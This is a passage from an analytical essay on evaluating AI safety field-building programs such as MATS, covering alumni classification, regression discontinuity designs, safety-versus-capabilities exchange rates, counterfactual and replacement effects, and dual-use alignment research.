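Two people should classify every job independently and publish how often they agreed, because they can reach similar retention rates while disagreeing about many individuals. Suppose both coders count 74 of 100 people as still in AI safety and 12 as having left. Of the remaining 14, the first coder counts 9 as still in the field, and the second counts only the other 5. Their retention rates are 83% and 79%, but they disagree about 14 people, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.55. If most of the 14 are policy staff, the written definition is probably unclear about policy, and the researchers can fix it before a third person settles the remaining cases.

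Evaluators should fix the definition before anyone sees the results. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs had specified its outcome measures before a cohort began. Fixing the definition early matters even more if a program wants credit for its alumni's careers. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who barely got in with those who narrowly missed, a method called regression discontinuity. People just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so a jump in later outcomes there is evidence that the program made a difference. The main outcome would be full-time AI safety work eighteen months after the decision.

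The proposal is plausible because admission scores are probably imprecise near the cutoff. In one example Thomas-Walters cites, a senior researcher re-rated 60 junior researchers in hindsight, and the changes from the initial ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. Individual programs are too small for the method, so several would probably have to pool their data.

But a program's estimated effect could depend on the definition. Suppose that of 50 people who barely got in, 30 now do technical safety research and 8 do AI risk policy. Of 50 who narrowly missed, 15 do technical research and 20 do policy. If only technical research counts, the program appears to have doubled the share in the field, from 30% to 60%. If policy counts too, the share rises only from 70% to 76%, and the program seems to have mostly changed what kind of safety work people do. A program that chose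 its definition after seeing the data could present whichever result it preferred. One participant in the discussion of the proposal also worried that a program could run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was favorable.

Finally, somebody has to trace the people who don't answer. In 2024, MATS told a reader that it was researching where every alumnus had ended up, and that this information was usually public. It doesn't seem to have published the results in enough detail to reclassify them, though Kidd has said that an updated analysis is under way. The researchers should also look up the respondents, to compare their public profiles with their answers. If classifications based on public profiles are wrong for 10 of 72 respondents, they are presumably wrong for some nonrespondents too.

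If tracing everyone takes too long, a random sample would be enough. Suppose MATS had picked 20 of its 85 non-respondents at random, followed up by email, by phone and through mutual acquaintances until it had an answer for each, and found that 12 were doing alignment or control work. That would suggest that about 51 of the 85 were doing such work, and the estimate for all 157 alumni would be (56 + 51) ÷ 157, or 68%. With only 20 people in the sample, the estimate could still be off by about 10 points in either direction, but that margin gives a far narrower range than 36% to 90%.

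## Can people be weighted by their effect instead of counted in or out?

A retention study records the same exit for a researcher who leaves to teach piano and one who leaves to train stronger models. Someone who cares mainly about risk might prefer to give each person a weight: positive for safety work, negative for capabilities work and zero for the piano. For a training program, the total is:

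net effect = S·*b* − C·*h*

S is the number of people the program adds to safety work, and C is the number it adds to capabilities work. The average benefit of one added safety researcher is *b*, and the average harm of one added capabilities researcher is *h*. Both need the same unit, such as a change in the chance of catastrophe. (A plain count of alumni in safety is the special case where *b* is 1 and *h* is 0.)

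The program breaks even when S·*b* = C·*h*. Dividing both sides by S·*h* gives:

C/S = *b*/*h*

The right-hand side is the exchange rate, the number of added capabilities researchers it would take to cancel the benefit of one added safety researcher. If it is 5, a program that adds 10 people to safety does good on balance as long as it adds fewer than 50 to capabilities.

A person's effect can't be used to test whether she is still in the field, because nobody can observe what would have happened without her. The formula uses only average effects, which are easier to estimate, but nobody has measured those either.

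### Exchange rates from 5 to 100

In May 2023, Kidd replied on behalf of MATS to critics of field-building. He estimated that one additional typical MATS fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. His reasons were that most capabilities researchers do things he considered pointless, such as image generation, and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. The first reason makes *h* small and the second makes *b* large.

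The AI researcher Richard Ngo seems to have held a similar view. In *Agrippa's Shortform*, Agrippa, who wanted effective altruists to shun people who do capabilities work, attributed to Ngo the opinion that gaining one safety researcher for every five capabilities researchers tolerated "seems worth it". That would put the exchange rate at 5 or more. Agrippa doubted it, partly because safety researchers might conclude only that a system is unsafe, and the labs might carry on anyway. In that case *b* would be close to zero, however good the research was.

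By 2026, Kidd had raised his estimate. In a comment on field-building, he put the break-even point at probably closer to one safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, though he added that 1:10 wasn't crazy. He didn't show a calculation for either the old or new estimate, so both are best treated as informed guesses, and they differ by up to a factor of 20.

His first reason applies less well to MATS alumni than to capabilities researchers in general. If most capabilities researchers are harmless because they work on image generation, then the harm comes from the minority who make the most powerful models stronger. An alumnus who moves to capabilities may well join that minority. On the other hand, someone who has spent months studying AI risk may be more willing than her colleagues to change course when she sees alarming evidence, which would make her *h* smaller than theirs.

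The second reason depends on how quickly the easy problems run out. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* divided a 10% chance that the field would avert disaster by the expected number of people in the field. A reader made the related point that this gives the average benefit per person, whereas *b* is the benefit of adding one more. Suppose that 1,000 people have a 10% chance of success and 500 would have had 8%. The average benefit is 0.01 percentage points per person, but each of the last 500 adds only 0.004. The same correction applies to *h*, probably more strongly, because capabilities research is a bigger field.

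At a rate of 100, where one person in safety offsets 100 in capabilities, a fellowship that sent 2 of its 100 fellows into safety and the other 98 into capabilities would be worth running, since 2 × 100 is more than 98. Anyone who would refuse to fund that fellowship does not accept the rate, at least for the capabilities jobs that fellows are likely to get.

### Eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities

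The 8:1 ratio of MATS alumni in safety roles to those in capabilities comes from the same comment. He thinks MATS would still break even if that ratio were 1:100.

If the ratio describes the same people as a published retention or conversion figure, dividing that figure by 8 gives the share working in capabilities. MATS reported 80% for its pre-2025 alumni, which implies that 10% work in capabilities and 10% do neither safety nor capabilities work. The 75% for pre-2026 alumni implies about 9% in capabilities.

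MATS does not appear to have published the career data behind Kidd's 8:1 ratio, so outsiders can't check who counts as working on capabilities. The 2025 alumni survey doesn't help, because MATS tabulated how many respondents worked at a frontier lab but didn't separate capabilities roles from other roles. Still, Kidd runs the program and would presumably prefer a more flattering number, which is some reason to believe him.

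In 2023 he thought it very unlikely that MATS produced even 1 to 5 typical capabilities researchers per cohort. If 10% of participants join capabilities work, a cohort of 98, the size of the eighth, would produce about 10. His conclusion still holds despite the error if his exchange rate is right. With 78 people in safety, each offsetting 5 capabilities researchers, the benefit is equivalent to removing 390 capabilities researchers, and the 10 who join capabilities reduce that only to 380.

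Misclassification changes the ratio much faster than it changes a retention rate. Take nine alumni, eight in safety and one in capabilities, and suppose that two of the eight really do capabilities work. The ratio falls from 8:1 to 6:3, or 2:1, because each correction shrinks one side and enlarges the other. The number in safety has fallen by only a quarter. The table shows what happens to the net effect, measured in multiples of *h*:

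| Exchange rate (*b*/*h*) | 8 in safety, 1 in capabilities | 6 in safety, 3 in capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 799 | 597 |
| 5 | 39 | 27 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.8 |

At Kidd's rates, the error amounts to between a quarter and a third of the benefit, and the program still looks excellent. Its net effect could be negative only if one capabilities researcher does at least twice as much harm as one safety researcher does good. So people who disagree about whether MATS does good on balance will learn little from a more careful count of its alumni unless they first roughly agree on this ratio.

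The ratio may also get worse with time. People discussing university safety groups a few years ago pointed out that students who start out keen on safety can later move to capabilities. One guessed that such groups produced 10 to 50 safety researchers for each capabilities researcher, but didn't trust the numbers. Another expected fewer than 10, and noted that most of the effect appears several years after students first get involved.

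### Does a better ratio make the world safer?

Another argument for field-building doesn't require estimates of *b* and *h*. Suppose the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10:1. If a program adds 500 people to each group, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, a ratio of 7:1. The program has improved the balance even though half its people went into capabilities. These numbers are invented, and the person who proposed them thought 50% going into capabilities was a very pessimistic assumption for MATS.

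The arithmetic is right, but it shows a benefit only if the ratio is what matters. It would be if, for example, AI became dangerous after another 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work and the outcome depended on how much safety research was finished by then.

- Without the program, 10,000 capabilities researchers reach the danger point in 10 years. By then, 1,000 safety researchers have done 10,000 researcher-years of work.
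- With the program, 10,500 capabilities researchers get there in about 9.5 years. By then, 1,500 safety researchers have done about 14,300 researcher-years.

The program increases the safety work finished in time by 43%, and the loss of almost six months hardly matters. But if the outcome depends on a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate, the program has done harm, because the negotiators now run out of time. The same is true of research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last, because extra people can't speed it up. MATS has said that it tries to make safety research run in parallel as far as mentors and talent allow, and that slower, sequential work would be more prudent if powerful AI were further off. The argument therefore suits people who expect powerful AI soon and think that many researchers can usefully work at once.

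Even then, the argument sets a very low bar. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers stays at 10:1 if a program adds 500 people to safety and 5,000 to capabilities, and improves if it adds 4,999 to capabilities. In effect, the argument uses the current ratio as the rate at which safety researchers offset capabilities researchers. But if the average AI researcher does a lot of damage, a program can be better than that average and still do harm. Even a much better ratio might not be enough, since 100 capabilities researchers could conceivably build something lethal before 10,000 safety researchers knew how to control it.

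The ratio also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Kidd has put the field at 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs, against 1,100 in the 2025 field count. If there were 22,000 capabilities researchers, the ratio would be 20:1 using the field count and 5.5:1 using the top of Kidd's range. Under the argument, a broader definition of safety work therefore lowers the acceptable number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher, even though nobody's work has changed.

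### What would the alumni have done otherwise?

S and C are the numbers of people a program *adds* to each kind of work, but alumni figures include everyone who ends up there. To get S and C from those figures, we need to subtract the people who would have been there anyway.

Suppose a program has 100 alumni, with 80 in safety, 10 in capabilities and 10 doing something else. If 50 of them would have worked in safety and 20 in capabilities without the program, it has added 30 people to safety and removed 10 from capabilities, so it does good at any exchange rate. If instead 70 would have worked in safety, 2 in capabilities and 28 in subjects such as pure mathematics, it has added 10 people to safety and 8 to capabilities. In that second case, at an exchange rate of 5, its net benefit is 42 times *h*, compared with 390 times *h* if we credit it with all its alumni. At a rate of 0.5, crediting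 it with all its alumni gives a benefit of 30 times *h*, but its net effect is a harm of 3 times *h*.

Kidd argued in 2023 that most MATS fellows would have ended up in AI or machine learning anyway. The typical fellow was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also tried to discourage people who just wanted an AI career by advertising mainly through AI safety channels, paying much less than an industry internship and asking applicants to engage with hard questions about AI safety.

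This is decent evidence that MATS adds few people to capabilities work, although a physics student who would have found some job in machine learning anyway might not have found one at a frontier lab. But the same evidence reduces the credit MATS can take for bringing people into AI safety, because people who hear about a fellowship through AI safety channels and accept less money to attend are the most likely to have entered the field without it.

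Kidd has since said he thinks many of them would otherwise have applied for grants, moved to a city with safety researchers and hoped that a mentor answered their emails. If he is right, the program mainly makes people good researchers sooner, and a count of who is in the field will miss most of that benefit. It would appear as a higher *b* rather than a higher S, because the same person does better work.

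### Who fills the empty post?

A person's effect also depends on who would have done her job. If the next-best candidate would have done 80% as much in a safety post, the person who gets it adds only the remaining 20%. The same applies to a capabilities post. Let *r*ₛ and *r*꜀ be the shares that a replacement would have done in each kind of job. Then:

adjusted exchange rate = (*b*/*h*) × (1 − *r*ₛ) ÷ (1 − *r*꜀)

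Here *b* and *h* are the effects of the work itself. If the unadjusted rate is 10, and replacements would do 80% of the safety work but only 50% of the capabilities work, the adjusted rate is 4. If they would do 50% of the safety work and 90% of the capabilities work, it is 50. Two people who agree about the value of safety research could therefore reach very different exchange rates because they disagree about the job market.

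Junior safety researchers look fairly easy to replace. According to Kidd, MATS accepts about 15% of applicants, and many of those it rejects are very capable, including some who have already done safety research. Senior researchers look harder to replace, because few people can supervise others. A frontier lab can offer more money than a safety nonprofit and presumably has many good candidates for a pretraining job, which suggests that *r*꜀ is high too. Nobody seems to have estimated either share.

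The person who fills the post also leaves a job. Suppose Ana leaves a safety nonprofit for a capabilities job, Ben moves from another safety nonprofit to replace her, and Chloe leaves an ordinary software company to replace Ben. The safety field has lost Ana and gained Chloe, so its loss is the difference between what the two would contribute, plus any disruption from the moves. If nobody had come from outside the field, it would have ended up with an empty post.

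The chain can also run the other way. When an alumnus beats another applicant to a safety job, the other applicant may not find one, and some applicants then turn to capabilities. In discussions of field-building, people have reported recent graduates applying for both kinds of job at once, and fellows joking that they would have to work on capabilities if they couldn't find a safety job. Kidd notes that rejected applicants in this field have few second-choice employers, and that their best option is often a computer science PhD or a job at a regular technology company. If there are fewer safety jobs than qualified people, adding more qualified people may raise C without raising S much.

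Randomly admitting some applicants and rejecting others would measure part of this. Kidd has discussed doing this for a cohort of more than 100, with results after 6 to 18 months. A trial of that size could detect a large effect on the number of people in safety, but an effect on the number in capabilities would be hard to detect. If 10 of 100 admitted applicants and 7 of 100 rejected ones went into capabilities, the difference could easily be due to chance. Eighteen months is also too short to count people who leave safety later. And the trial would miss displacement outside the two groups, because the person who lost a job to an alumnus may never have applied to MATS.

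### When safety work also speeds up AI

The formula assigns safety researchers a benefit and no harm, yet some alignment techniques also make models more useful. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that most practical alignment techniques both bring powerful AI closer and improve the odds that it goes well, so putting them in one category loses the important information. On this view, RLHF is both an alignment and a capabilities technique, and its critics are really objecting to the ratio between the two. Gooen and Shovelain had already proposed limits on such a ratio in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, where they modeled how much general AI knowledge a project could produce for each unit of safety knowledge before it stopped being beneficial.

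The correction to the formula is simple. Suppose that each safety researcher speeds up AI by *l* times as much as a capabilities researcher does. Then:

net effect = S·(*b* − *l*·*h*) − C·*h*

The break-even point falls from *b*/*h* to *b*/*h* − *l*. If the exchange rate, *b*/*h*, is 5 and *l* is 0.2, the break-even point falls to 4.8, which hardly matters. If the exchange rate is 0.1 with the same *l*, the break-even point is negative, which means safety researchers do harm on average and a program can't help by adding more of them.

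The average effect, however, could be much worse than the median. Kidd's estimates are for median researchers, and the median safety researcher does not invent a technique like RLHF. Suppose that one in 500 produces a technique that speeds up AI as much as 1,000 capabilities researchers would, and that the others have no such effect. The average *l* is then 2, although the median is zero. This lowers an exchange rate of 5 to 3 and an exchange rate of 1 to −1. Rare successes also raise the average *b*, so the net effect depends on whether the techniques that most improve safety are also the ones that most speed up AI.

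A more radical objection is that much alignment work helps only with current systems. A participant in one discussion distinguished methods that keep a model reliable within familiar limits from methods that would still work on something far more intelligent than people. If the first kind makes models profitable without leading to the second, its developers belong mostly in C. The participant no longer held the most extreme version of this view, and allowed that always keeping the first kind ahead of what companies deploy may be the way to reach the second. But someone who accepted even a moderate version could easily reclassify two of Kidd's eight alumni as working on capabilities.

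One person who had disagreed with Agrippa conceded four years later that Agrippa had been closer to the truth, but thought that everyone should first have asked what alignment research and capabilities research are, and whether anyone could draw a clear line between them. Giving each person two numbers, one for safety and one for speed, would remove the need for a line, but it would require far more judgment than sorting people into two groups, because a coder would have to estimate both effects for every job.

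### Does field-building have to answer for the labs?

Worry about catastrophic risk helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some critics conclude from this that efforts to spread that worry have probably done much more harm than good, if the labs' effects are counted. A few founders could then outweigh all the fellowship alumni, whether the alumni's effects were good or bad.

The total effect of field-building is V + *a*·L, where L is the net effect of founding the labs, *a* is the share of L for which field-building is responsible, and V is the value of everything else field-building has done. With V at 100 and L at −400, field-building has done harm on balance if it is responsible for more than a quarter of L. If the labs' safety research and influence outweigh the acceleration, L is positive and a larger share raises the total. People can disagree about the total because they disagree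 about *a*, L, or both.

One reply is that anyone who counts such distant harms against field-building must also count equally distant benefits in its favor. These include a long public record of people who worried about AI for altruistic reasons, which others now draw on when deciding what to do. The person who made this reply thought the record might outweigh the harm from labs accelerating AI, but still found it plausible that field-building's total effect was negative. Counting only the harms is unfair, but the reply doesn't establish whether the benefits are larger.

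Another defense is that the labs did not speed up AI enough to deprive the world of much useful preparation, and that without the movement people would have faced the same dangers with less understanding of them. On this view, L is small and V is large. A historian could partly test whether L is small by finding out which of the labs' main advances other companies were already close to making. Testing whether V is large is harder, because it requires guessing who else would have started to worry, and when.

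The dispute matters less when deciding whether to fund a new fellowship. So much money and talent now enter AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk that one more program probably does little to speed up AI development. A funder could believe that field-building did great harm in the 2010s and still support a program today, if its alumni are unlikely to start the next frontier lab.

The person who asked for costs and benefits to be counted with equal breadth also thinks that some kinds of field-building are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. They suggest judging a program by where it sends people. They consider it a bad sign if most go to places that reward them for building more powerful systems or gaining power themselves, and a good sign if their main incentive is to help others understand AI accurately. Under this test, a safety researcher at a frontier lab could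 count against a program, even though Kidd presumably counts her in its favor in the 8:1 ratio.
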